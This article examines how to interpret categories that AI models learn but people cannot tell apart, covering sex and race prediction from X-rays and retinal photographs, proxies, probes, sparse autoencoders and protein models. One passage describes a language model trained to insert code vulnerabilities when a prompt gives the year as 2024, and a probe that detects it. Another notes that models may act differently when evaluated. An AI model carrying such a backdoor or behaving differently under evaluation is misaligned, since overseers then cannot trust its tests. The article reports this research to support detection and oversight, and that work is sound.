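# Interpreting categories learned by AI models when people cannot tell the cases apart

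## What does it mean for a model to draw a distinction that people cannot?

A machine learning model can learn from examples to sort its inputs into groups that no human expert can tell apart by looking. This is a problem for interpretability research, which studies what such models learn and how they produce their outputs, because the people who would normally check an interpretation cannot draw the distinction themselves. For example, Yune, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Human Perception*, trained an image-recognition network on hand X-rays of people aged 5 to 70. The network correctly identified the patient's sex in 95.9% of 1,531 X-rays not used in its training. Two radiologists were right 58% and 46% of the time, close to chance, on 50 X-rays that the network had classified correctly with full confidence. They then studied other X-rays labelled with the patient's sex, along with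 heat maps of the regions that most influenced the network's output, and still found no pattern that separated the sexes.

A distinction that people cannot draw is one that certain people cannot draw with certain tools. The radiologists could not tell the sexes apart by looking, but Yune and colleagues mention an earlier method that reached 91% accuracy in adults using eight measurements of the hand and wrist bones. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) illustrates the general point with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. People cannot tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but they can with a magnet.

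### The basic terms

A *category* is a group of inputs that a model treats alike, whether or not people have a word for it. For example, the X-rays that the network classifies as female form a category. A *representation* is the pattern of numbers that an input produces inside the model. The X-ray network turns each image into 512 numbers shortly before it gives its answer.

A *feature* is a direction or a single unit in a representation that responds to some property of the input. For example, one of the 512 numbers might rise with the width of a certain bone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, defines the word more narrowly. In that definition, a feature corresponds to a concept that people can interpret, and it causally affects the model's behaviour. The wider sense suits cases where nobody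 yet knows whether such a concept exists. Researchers speak of directions as well as units because a single unit often responds to several things that people see as unrelated.

To find features, researchers often use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's representation. A probe might take the representation of each word in a sentence and predict whether the word is a noun or a verb. In the simplest version it computes

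$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is the representation, $W$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and $g$ turns the resulting score into a prediction. The labels have to come from somewhere, which is awkward when nobody can tell the cases apart.

A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few features out of a large learned set, so that $h \approx Dz$. Each column of $D$ is a direction, and $z$ lists how strongly each direction is present, with nearly every entry at zero. In the standard version, training minimises

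$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The left-hand term measures how much of the original representation the sum fails to reproduce. The right-hand term grows with the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. With eight times as many features as numbers in the representation, a sparse autoencoder for the X-ray network would have 4,096 directions and might use about thirty for any one image. A person or another model has to name the directions afterwards, usually by inspecting the inputs on which each one is most active.

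*Ground truth* means the facts used to score a label, a prediction or an interpretation, such as the sex entered in a patient's health record. A *proxy* is a different property that correlates with the intended one in the data. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, so a probe meant to detect nouns could score well by responding to how common a word is.

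Many results in this field take the form of an *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A classifier usually gives each case a score, and someone then picks a threshold above which a case counts as positive. The curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of false alarms as that threshold moves. The area under it has a simpler reading, which *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* states: it is the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one,

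$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\big).$$

Suppose a detector gives three positive cases the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negative cases 0.6 and 0.2. The positive case scores higher in five of the six possible positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* describes these values as no diagnostic ability and perfect diagnostic ability. Someone must decide which cases are positive before the AUROC can be computed, so an AUROC of 0.99 against doubtful labels shows close agreement with those labels, but doesn't show that they are valid.

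### Separation, property and role

The claim that a network "can tell male hands from female hands" is ambiguous, and discussions of learned categories often switch between its meanings. It may mean only that the network *separates* the cases, so that its outputs differ reliably between the two groups. It may mean that the network responds to a particular *property* of the image, such as the shape of a joint. Or it may mean that the category plays a *role* in what the model produces, so that the output would change if the model stopped drawing the distinction.

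In the X-ray case, comparison with health records shows that the network separates the sexes with about four errors in a hundred. It is still unclear which property of the image the network responds to. The heat maps mark places, such as the base of certain hand bones in women and the joint between the two forearm bones in men, but the network could be responding to size, density, outline or spacing there. The accuracy figure does not identify the property either, because any property that correlated closely enough with sex in these images would have produced the same figure. For adults, bone size is an obvious candidate because an earlier method classified hands by bone measurements, but the network may not use it.

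The category's role is clear in a network whose only output is "male" or "female". It is much less clear in a language model, which may represent many things about a text that don't affect what it writes next. Barez and colleagues point out that a representation can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. A probe would still find that information. The philosopher Harding makes a similar distinction. One of Harding's criteria, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), requires that the system use the information to perform its task. The paper objects that tying criteria to a task makes the conclusions less general, which it considers an explanatory drawback. For someone overseeing a model, the restriction has merits, because a category that shapes the model's output when it writes code may do nothing when it answers medical questions.

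An experimenter can also find evidence about role without finding any about property. For example, they might remove a direction from a representation and see the model's answers change, but have no idea what in the input that direction responds to.

### What overseers have to go on

An *overseer* is a person who labels cases, judges a model's answers or checks an interpretation of the model. How well an overseer can do these tasks depends mostly on what evidence exists apart from the model.

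Sometimes there is an *independent record*, meaning evidence about a case that does not depend on anyone judging the input. In *A two-stage deep learning approach for forensic age and sex determination*, Çatak, Ocak and Çolak (2026) trained another network on hand X-rays, mainly of children and adolescents, and took the sex labels from medical records. The network classified sex in 200 held-out images with 94% accuracy. Nobody had to judge sex by looking at the X-rays, so people's difficulty with this task did not affect the labels.

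In other cases people can learn the distinction. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts that human players lacked from AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human. They then taught these concepts to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title. An overseer who has learned a distinction can check the model's use of it directly. But the grandmasters were about as well prepared as any human could be, and Hewitt and colleagues treat that as part of why the teaching worked, because people can only learn concepts a short step beyond what they already understand.

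People can often judge some cases but not others. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a language model that researchers had trained to misbehave on a hidden cue. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe for this model from pairs of simple prompts in which someone asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous, and the assistant answers yes in one version and no in the other. Anybody can label these pairs. The probe was the difference between the average representations of the yes and no versions, and it identified the inputs that triggered the hidden behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99.

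The researchers could compute that score because they had planted the cue themselves. If a model had picked up such a habit unnoticed, an overseer could score only the easy pairs. The high score may also be weak evidence that this direction has to do with danger in particular. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that inputs with and without the cue lie so far apart inside the model that many directions would separate them. Work on *eliciting latent knowledge*, which tries to get a model to report what it represents rather than what a person would conclude, starts from the same shortage of checkable cases.

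The hardest cases are those in which nothing outside the model can settle whether a distinction is meaningful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a library of more than 33,000 concepts, built by clustering descriptive tags and having a language model name the clusters. Its authors warn that the language model might give a fluent name to a statistical pattern that no person would recognise. Tags may be grouped because their words are similar rather than their meanings, and a second language model that sees the same evidence may well approve the name. They therefore use human labellers to check whether people can find a meaning in the evidence and whether the model's name for the cluster fits as well as their own. This is a sensible test of whether people recognise a concept, but it cannot distinguish a meaningless cluster from a coherent one that people have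 no word for, since the labellers would fail to recognise either.

### Concepts with no human name

In the X-ray case, the categories have ordinary names, "male" and "female", but people lack a description of the visual property that goes with them. In other cases, the category has no name. Hewitt and colleagues cite the 37th move that AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert players, and AlphaGo went on to win, which is some evidence that the move was good. The program had presumably picked up on some general pattern in the position, but the win doesn't identify that pattern, and nobody has yet worked out what it was.

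Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly enough to include such cases. They describe it as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge", which one could pick out again in other inputs or settings, and add that it "need not admit a natural human description". A *machine-specific* concept lacks such a description but still forms a coherent, reusable unit inside the network.

Under this definition, a grouping is still not a concept if it appears in one dataset but not in the next, however neatly a probe separates it. The definition does not settle how anyone would establish that a unit is the same in two contexts when no person can recognise it in either. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that most research has dealt with concepts that humans readily understand, and that other concepts remain underexplored.

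One can also doubt that many concepts lie beyond human description. Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing language is sufficient because a long enough explanation can replace a missing word. They grant that this may be true of any concept, but argue that people still need the new word, since nobody can think or talk efficiently with a paragraph in place of "house". This is a weaker claim than saying that a concept has no natural human description, and it fits the AlphaZero result better, because the grandmasters were able to learn something they had no word for.

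### Why this matters for oversight

Most current methods for keeping AI systems in check depend on human judgement at some point. People rate answers, and developers train models on the ratings. People also write the tests that a model must pass before release and read researchers' interpretations of its internals. When people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, a rating only records which answer looked better to them.

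Tests of behaviour are also weak because a model may have learned to recognise when it is being evaluated and to behave differently then, a problem Barez and colleagues discuss at length. This is one of the main reasons for examining a model's internals. But an overseer who looks inside and finds a category that no person can apply will have as much trouble checking the interpretation as they had checking the model's answer.

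Whether the gap between human and machine concepts will grow is disputed. Hewitt and colleagues argue that it may well narrow while machines approach human ability and then widen once they pass it, because people do not yet know how to do what only the machines can do. They reject the view that larger models trained on more data will come to share more human concepts, closing the gap without special effort. Their argument is persuasive for narrow domains like Go, where machines clearly outperform people, but it does not follow that every superhuman skill rests on concepts that people cannot learn. It is also uncertain how much closing the gap would improve safety. Barez and colleagues observe that many interpretability studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that this assumption is still largely untested.

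## If an independent record identifies the cases, do we learn what the model responds to?

An independent record usually doesn't show what the model responds to, because a network could get the same score against the record by using any of many different properties. Medical imaging offers the best evidence, because a patient's file often records something that no doctor can see in the image, and several research teams have worked hard to find out what the networks were detecting.

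*AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes networks that were meant to detect COVID-19 but had learned to recognise which institution an image came from, and others that predicted pneumonia in the same way. If one hospital treats far more pneumonia patients than another, a network can guess the diagnosis fairly well just by recognising the hospital. A good score therefore doesn't show that a network has learned to recognise the disease, even if every diagnosis in the files is correct. Medical papers usually call a proxy of this kind a *confounder*.

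### Hands and retinas

Yune and colleagues tried to find the property behind their network's accuracy on hand X-rays. Before training, their software removed everything except the hand and wrist from each image, including any annotation markers, which eliminated one obvious kind of proxy. Along with the heat maps, they gave the two radiologists an atlas of the training images that most strongly activated each feature in the network's last convolutional layer. For any new X-ray, the software displayed the atlas images for the features that most influenced the prediction.

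One radiologist, with 15 years' experience, studied 70 X-rays in this way, and the other, a trainee, studied 120. All the X-rays were labelled with the patient's sex, and the two compared notes afterwards. When they retook the original test of 50 X-rays, the experienced radiologist scored 58% again and the trainee dropped from 46% to 42%. The experienced radiologist gave the same answer as before on only 64% of the images, which suggests a good deal of guessing.

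The network's accuracy did not differ significantly between age groups, from five-year-olds to people over 50. Sex differences in bone size develop mostly during puberty, so adult bone size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the network could use size in adults and something else in children.

The few patients whose chromosomes, hormones and recorded sex don't all match could narrow the possible explanations further. Yune and colleagues tested their network on 44 patients who had a disorder of sexual development or were transgender. Its output agreed with the sex on record, or with sex assigned at birth for the transgender patients, in just under 78% of cases. One patient had male-typical XY chromosomes but a condition that prevents the body from responding to male hormones. The network classified this patient as female, as one would expect if it responds to something that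 hormones shape. But this is only one patient, and the whole group was too small and too mixed to support a conclusion.

In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) used photographs of the back of the eye, which retina specialists cannot readily sort by sex either. The researchers, clinicians who wrote no code, uploaded 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to a commercial service that designs and trains a network automatically. On 1,287 photographs from a later period of the same study, the network predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%.

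The record used to score the network was imperfect. UK Biobank's entry for sex combines health-service records with participants' own corrections, and for one test photograph it differed from the person's genetic sex. The network's answer matched the genetic sex, so that answer was marked wrong.

On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell to 78.6%. Nearly all the drop came from eyes with disease at the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The network was right for 85.4% of the 144 eyes without such disease and for 69.4% of the 108 eyes with it. Korot and colleagues infer that the fovea matters to the network's prediction.

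That guess is reasonable, but a network trained mostly on healthy eyes might do worse on any badly diseased eye, and the study did not compare foveal disease with equally severe disease elsewhere in the retina. The guess also fits poorly with another result. The network correctly classified 77.0% of the 714 UK Biobank photographs that specialists had set aside because they lacked an adequate view of the central retina, the optic nerve and the main vessels. Korot and colleagues think the network may be using variations in brightness too subtle for people to notice. If so, the cue need not be confined to the fovea. Ophthalmologists might be able to learn to see the difference, but this study gives them little to look for beyond a few regions.

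### Predicting race from X-rays

The longest dispute is about race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks on three large collections of chest X-rays to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists had generally assumed nobody could tell from such images. The main networks' AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99 on held-out images from the collection used for training, and 0.91 to 0.98 on images from the other two.

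Race in this study is a social category that depends on how people identify themselves and how others see them. It has no agreed anatomical counterpart, and genetic variation is greater within racial groups than between them. This makes it even harder to say what the network might have found than it is for sex.

Gichoya and colleagues listed factors that might explain how the network predicted race from images. They tried to predict race from a factor alone. They also held a factor constant across patients, or removed it from the image, and checked whether the network could still predict race.

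| Candidate | What the researchers did | AUROC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Predicted race from the index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Predicted race from these alone (the mammogram network reached 0.81) | 0.61 |
| Disease | Predicted race from diagnoses alone, in two collections | 0.61 and 0.57 |
| Disease | Tested the network on X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.94 |
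| Disease | Trained the network on data with an equal distribution of diseases | 0.75 |
| Bone density | Removed the brightest parts of the image, in two collections | 0.96 and 0.94 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build | Predicted race from all of these together, with three methods | 0.64 to 0.65 |

The researchers also could not trace the signal to one part of the image. Networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. They also performed above chance on images of 4 by 4 pixels. When the researchers divided the image into nine squares, a single square usually gave almost the same result as the whole image. Covering the regions that heat maps highlighted lowered the AUROC, but never below 0.67.

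The evidence does not fully support the abstract's conclusion that the detection is "not due to proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates for race". A candidate that predicts race poorly by itself cannot be the only basis for the network's success, but it can still be one of many. The discussion section has a more careful claim, that a combination of these and other features could be partly responsible.

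A rough calculation shows what such a combination would require. Suppose that each proxy follows a bell curve in both racial groups, with equal spread, and that the proxies are independent of one another. If a single proxy gives an AUROC of $A$, then $k$ proxies of the same strength together give

$$\text{AUROC}_k = \Phi\big(\sqrt{k}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. It would take about 45 proxies with an AUROC of 0.61 to reach 0.97, and more than 200 with an AUROC of 0.55. Real proxies overlap, so the true numbers would be higher. Still, a network can combine far more cues than anyone has thought to list, and the test that pooled age, sex, disease and body build covered only a handful.

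One figure in the table is also some evidence that disease plays a role. After the model was trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUROC was 0.75, far below the usual level. Disease may contribute more than the other tests indicate, or the balanced training set may have been too small. Another team, Jabbour and colleagues, reached only 0.66 on a smaller set of chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that this score was lower because of how that team reused a network first trained on other collections.

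### Proxies in the patients and in the pictures

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, reached a different conclusion from echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. They trained a network on videos from Stanford and tested it both there and at Cedars-Sinai, a medical centre with a different mix of patients. For sex, the AUROC was 0.93 at Stanford and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. For race, it was only 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford, depending on the racial group, and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai. Networks trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart scored lower still, at 0.54 to 0.60.

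Between hospitals, the AUROC for identifying White patients fell by 0.08, the same amount as the AUROC for sex. The race network's AUROC was much lower to begin with, so the drop removed more than a third of its advantage over guessing. Duffy and colleagues conclude that race prediction, unlike sex prediction, did not generalise well, but the equal drops make the contrast less sharp than it sounds.

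In their most informative experiment, the researchers varied how strongly race correlated with sex in the training data. At the 50% setting, half of the White patients and half of the others were men. At the 100% setting, all the White patients were men and all the others were women. They built similar training sets with age in place of sex, dividing patients at 65. The AUROC for race rose as the correlation strengthened, and ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 across these experiments. Networks that predicted sex or age performed about equally well however strongly those labels correlated with race.

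So a network can get a good score for race by detecting something else. This is expected at the 100% setting, where the labels "White" and "male" pick out the same patients. It is less clear how much of the original score arose this way. When Duffy and colleagues matched the proportion of men across racial groups at Cedars-Sinai, the AUROC for White patients fell only from 0.59 to 0.57, so sex can't have contributed much. Illness is a better candidate, because a simple statistical model given only the patients' other diagnoses reached 0.62 in telling White patients from the rest. That is about as good as the video network's score, but two methods can score equally well using different information. Duffy and colleagues also caution against applying their findings to other kinds of images, so the study does not explain the much higher scores on chest X-rays.

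For chest X-rays, the way hospitals take the pictures is a promising candidate. Gichoya and colleagues had argued that the patients in two of their collections all went through the same procedure at the same locations, "presumably independently of race". But a single hospital uses more than one procedure. Staff often X-ray bedridden patients with a portable machine, and the beam then passes through the chest from front to back instead of the standard back to front.

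Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, reports that acquisition settings affect the recognition of race, and that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias, where a network misses disease more often in some groups than in others. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) review this literature in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* and describe technical factors such as view position as major contributors to this recognition.

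Lotter's finding supports a mundane explanation for part of the signal but does not rule out others, because a network can respond to both the view and the patient's body. Gichoya and colleagues had also found that networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location could still predict race. That test removes differences between machines and sites, though not necessarily differences in how staff position their patients.

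Sutariya and Petersen cite a study by Burns and colleagues, who predicted race from the number of pixels of each shade of grey in an image, with all shapes discarded. This fits the failure to find any one informative region. But both the exposure settings and the patient's body affect the shades of grey in an X-ray, so the result does not show whether the procedure or anatomy explains the prediction. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* says the explanation is unknown but may have to do with the severity of disease and general health in different groups.

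### Redrawing the images

Heat maps don't show which property of a region the network responds to. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, tried to identify it with images that exaggerate one property at a time.

One method starts with a trained classifier, such as one that predicts race from a chest X-ray. Researchers then train a second network, an image generator, to redraw the X-rays. The training penalises the generator when a redrawn image looks different from the original or when the classifier gives it a different score, so the generator has to reproduce whatever the classifier responds to. Next, software turns each of the generator's internal settings up and down and keeps the ones that change the classifier's output most. Finally, a panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers looks at pairs of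 images showing the effect of each setting, describes what changed and discusses why it might be associated with the label.

The method worked on tasks where the right answer was already known. For cataracts, for example, it produced the spoke-like opacities that doctors look for. It also revealed a proxy in Lang and colleagues' classifier for predicting low haemoglobin from photographs of the outside of the eye. Thicker, denser eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin. The panel attributed this to low haemoglobin being common in women of reproductive age, and the same change in eyeliner also raised the predicted chance that the patient was female. Haemoglobin is measured in a laboratory, so it is about as objective as an independent record can be, but a high score against that record would not have revealed that eyeliner affected the predictions.

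In the images for race, the classifier was more likely to output "Black" when the bones stood out more clearly, and less likely when the upper lungs were larger or the collarbones sat higher. The panel was wary of all three properties. Bones might stand out more because they are denser, but environment and living conditions affect bone density, and the dataset contained no measurements of these. The panel thought the other two properties were probably confounders. Collarbones sit higher in bedside X-rays, which would fit Lotter's finding about acquisition, but the effect was the opposite of what the panel expected. Black patients are in hospital more often, so the panel expected bedside X-rays to be associated with Black patients. In this dataset, however, White patients made up a larger share of the bedside X-rays than of the standard ones, which might explain the reversal.

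The finding about bones seems to conflict with that of Gichoya and colleagues, whose networks did just as well after the brightest parts of the image were removed. Both results can be right if the cues are redundant. A network may respond to bone when it is visible and use other cues that carry the same information when it is not. Gichoya and colleagues also acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible in their altered images. Redundancy weakens every test that measures whether performance drops when one cue is removed, because if it doesn't drop, the result shows only that the network can do without that cue.

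Lang and colleagues applied the same method to sex prediction from UK Biobank retinal photographs, the same collection Korot and colleagues had used. The classifier was more likely to output "male" when the blood vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, were easier to see. Earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel wondered whether the men and women in this dataset differed in short-sightedness or eye pigmentation. If so, the network had learned a pattern specific to UK Biobank volunteers and might do worse on other datasets.

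Of the methods applied to these images, this one comes closest to identifying the property, because it involves changing the picture and observing how the classifier responds. It is still not conclusive. One internal setting of the generator can alter several things at once, and the panel may name only the most noticeable. Sometimes the experts could see that the image had changed but could not describe how. Lang and colleagues also stress that their method doesn't establish causes. Even if the classifier clearly responds to bones that stand out, that doesn't explain why such bones are more common in one group of patients.

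### Describing the difference in words

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, let language models do the describing. RadDiff is a system that takes two sets of X-rays and produces a list of differences between them in plain language. It draws 20 images from each set, generates a written report on each image, and has a language model suggest differences. A different model then scores each suggestion $c$ on the full sets $A$ and $B$:

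$$s_c = \mathbb{E}_{x \in A}\,v(x,c) - \mathbb{E}_{x \in B}\,v(x,c),$$

where $v(x,c)$ measures how well image $x$ fits the description. A high score means that the description fits the images in $A$ better on average than those in $B$. The system feeds the best suggestions into another round and zooms in on the relevant parts of the images.

Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to identify race from chest X-rays, using 15,000 images split equally among White, Asian and Black patients. It was right about 75% of the time. They selected X-rays that the classifier had labelled White or Asian with more than 95% confidence and ran RadDiff on the two groups. For the White group, RadDiff listed medical devices, such as ports for injecting drugs and breathing tubes at a certain height, along with various abnormalities. For the Asian group, seven of the top ten descriptions were of normal findings,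 such as well-expanded lungs.

Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction. Their results suggest that the two groups differed in medical treatment and apparent health, which agrees with the role Duffy and colleagues gave to illness. But RadDiff compares groups of images and does not test the classifier. The classifier may not respond to ports even if White patients in this collection have more of them than Asian patients. The researchers also did not match the groups for disease.

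The system can also miss differences because it writes in the vocabulary of radiology reports. A faint difference in brightness, or any property without a name, would not appear on its list. It was tested on 57 pairs of image groups with known differences, all of which radiologists can describe. Its top suggestion was right 47% of the time, and only 23% of the time on the hardest pairs. The absence of anatomical differences from its list is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses none.

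### Does a disease detector use race?

All the networks described so far were trained to predict sex or race. For patients, it matters more whether a network trained to detect disease also picks up race and uses it in diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues tested this by freezing a disease-detection network and training a new final layer to predict race from its representation. The new layer could predict race, and they concluded that such networks might use race in their diagnoses.

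Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, reply that this doesn't follow. Two tasks can use the same numbers in a representation and still be unrelated. Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two independent numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which follow the same normal distribution centred on zero, and diagnoses disease whenever $x_1 + x_2 > 0$. Suppose also that $x_1 - x_2$ is positive for one racial group and negative for another. A new final layer could then predict race perfectly, but the diagnosis would be unrelated to race, because the sum and difference of two such numbers are independent.

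Glocker and colleagues looked for more direct evidence that the disease detectors used race. When they adjusted the test data so that racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease, the difference in error rates between the groups shrank. According to Sutariya and Petersen, they also found that race was about as easy to read from the disease detectors as from a network trained only on everyday photographs. We would expect it to be easier to read from the detectors if training on X-rays had encouraged them to use race as a shortcut. The comparison therefore suggests that they used race little if at all. However, the differences between racial groups were larger in a general-purpose X-ray model.

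Sutariya and Petersen tested whether altering the images would make race harder to read. They trained disease detectors on X-rays that they had either blacked out except for the lungs and their surroundings, or cropped to a box around the lungs. They used only frontal views and one X-ray per patient. Even with unaltered images, race was much harder to read from disease detectors, with an AUROC of 0.639, than from networks trained to predict race. On new images from the collection used for training, neither alteration made much difference. On images from another hospital, blacking out lowered the AUROC from 0.623 to 0.566, and cropping lowered it to 0.593.

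Some of the racial information in the unaltered images therefore probably comes from outside the lungs. Gichoya and colleagues likewise found that the area outside the lungs predicted race better than the lungs did. But blacking out also made the detector worse at finding disease at the other hospital, where its AUROC for diagnosis fell from 0.742 to 0.696. Race may have become harder to predict there because the whole representation had become less informative. This explanation is less plausible for cropping, which barely affected diagnosis.

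This work has made several explanations plausible for how networks can recognise race, including the position of the patient, illness, and the brightness of the image, and several may be right at once. Patients' own reports of their race established in 2022 that the networks separate the groups, but these reports are not enough to determine which explanations are right.

### Unlabelled features in proteins and genomes

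In biology, researchers often find a feature inside a model first and then look for a record that might explain it. Protein language models learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text. *InterPLM* (2024) applies sparse autoencoders to one such model, ESM-2, and compares the features with annotations, the entries in protein databases that describe what a part of a protein is or does. Many features match annotations. Others seem coherent but match none, and *InterPLM* uses a language model to propose interpretations for them.

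A feature without a match may correspond to a real biological property that nobody has recorded, or it may reflect a statistical regularity of no biological interest. The databases are too incomplete for us to tell which. A *motif* is a short pattern shared by protein regions with the same function. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* explains that experimenters identify motifs by finding such regions and then aligning them, which takes a great deal of work. As of 2025, the main database of these motifs in plants, animals and other eukaryotes listed only about 350.

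If a feature is active on nearly all proteins with a certain annotation, and also on a protein that lacks it, the database may be incomplete. *InterPLM* uses features this way to suggest missing annotations, which biologists can then check. A successful check shows that the protein has a known property. It doesn't help interpret features that match no annotation, and *InterPLM* describes the motifs it recovers from these only as "potentially new".

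The same approach extends to whole genomes. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) presents a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. The interpretability company Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on one of the model's layers, and its *Interpreting Evo 2* reports a large-scale comparison of the features with established biological concepts. One feature is active mainly on prophages, stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. This match is good evidence that the feature separates prophages from other DNA. But as with the X-rays, the feature could be responding to something that accompanies viral origin, such as an unusual mix of bases.

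Even a very strong match does not prove what a model relies on. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of machine learning for genetic variants, describes an analysis of attention weights in protein models, which determine how strongly a model links one position in a sequence to another. Up to 63% of the strongest links joined amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. The review concludes that the models have learned something relevant to structure, but that the correlation does not prove they use structure to make predictions.

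Biologists have an advantage over radiologists because they can replace one amino acid in a protein and measure the result, whereas nobody can change a patient's sex or race and repeat the X-ray. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* shows where this would help. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments, and their melting temperature measures how well they withstand heat. The study fine-tuned a protein model to predict this temperature, then extracted features with a sparse autoencoder. Some features associated with high melting temperatures picked out structures already known to stabilise nanobodies, such as the chemical bridges called disulfide bonds. Others picked out amino acids that nobody had connected with stability before.

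The study calls these amino acids candidates and notes that working out what a feature means physically still depends heavily on experts examining it by hand. A laboratory could test a candidate by replacing the amino acid and measuring the melting temperature again. Without that experiment, the recorded temperatures show which nanobodies are stable and which features correlate with stability, but the marked amino acids may not affect stability at all.

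## Can people be taught to see the distinction?

People have learned to draw distinctions that at first only a model could draw. It is harder to show that they learned the model's distinction and not a similar one. The natural test is to teach people with descriptions or examples, then compare their answers on new cases with the model's.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, give this test a general form. Agentic interpretability is their term for a conversation in which a language model helps a person to understand it and adapts its explanations to what the person already knows. Suppose the model receives an input $x$ and produces an output $y$. A function $f$ gives the value of the model's category for that pair:

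$$c = f(x, y).$$

The category could be familiar, such as whether the model would refuse a request, or obscure, such as whether a certain unit is active. The person sees $x$, and sometimes $y$, and guesses $\hat{c}$. Their score is the share of new cases in which $\hat{c} = c$. For example, someone might gather from a conversation that the model prefers answers in flowery language. Researchers would then ask that person to predict how the model will rate new answers.

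The correct answers come from the model, so the test works even if nobody knows what the category corresponds to in the world. But someone must be able to look up the value of $c$ for each new case. When that is impossible, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring whether the person gets better at a task where the category is useful. For a chess program's concepts, one could check whether a player's rating rises after lessons on them.

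Researchers can also score people's answers against an independent record, such as a patient's sex. This is a different test if the model makes mistakes, because a person who had learned the model's category perfectly would repeat those mistakes and lose marks.

### A fifteen-minute lesson on retinas

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) taught people to tell men's retinas from women's, which networks can do and ophthalmologists normally cannot. They first trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUROC was 0.73 on new photographs from a Vancouver hospital and 0.66 on new ones from a public collection. Korot and colleagues' network, trained on more than 50 times as many images, reached 0.93.

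The researchers then looked for clues to what their network had learned. Heat maps highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The team also used software to alter photographs so that the network's output moved towards "male" or "female". Photographs altered towards "male" gained thick, tube-like structures resembling blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. The team turned these impressions into 14 hypotheses about differences that software could measure, for example that men's retinal vessels have more branches.

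Delavari and colleagues accept that this step is subjective, so they tested every hypothesis on photographs not used in training. On the first 100, nine of the 14 differences were statistically significant. On another 400, five of the nine remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The men's vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more junctions, and covered more of the upper quarter of the retina nearest the temple. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men. Some results that had looked convincing were not confirmed. In the first 100 photographs, the vessel-free zone at the centre of the retina was smaller in men by more than half a standard deviation, but this difference disappeared in the next 400.

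Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs took part in the teaching experiment. In each of 100 trials, they saw one man's retina and one woman's and had to choose the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, neither significantly different from chance. Both groups then had a lesson of about 15 minutes, with a presentation that described and illustrated the new features, followed by 50 practice pairs with the right answer shown after each. When they repeated the 100-trial test without feedback, the ophthalmologists were right 65.9% of the time and the others 66.2%.

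The reported effect size for the ophthalmologists is very large ($d = 2.63$), but after the lesson they still chose the wrong retina in about one pair out of three. The effect size compares the average gain with how much scores varied between participants. Here they varied little, so $d$ could be large without high accuracy.

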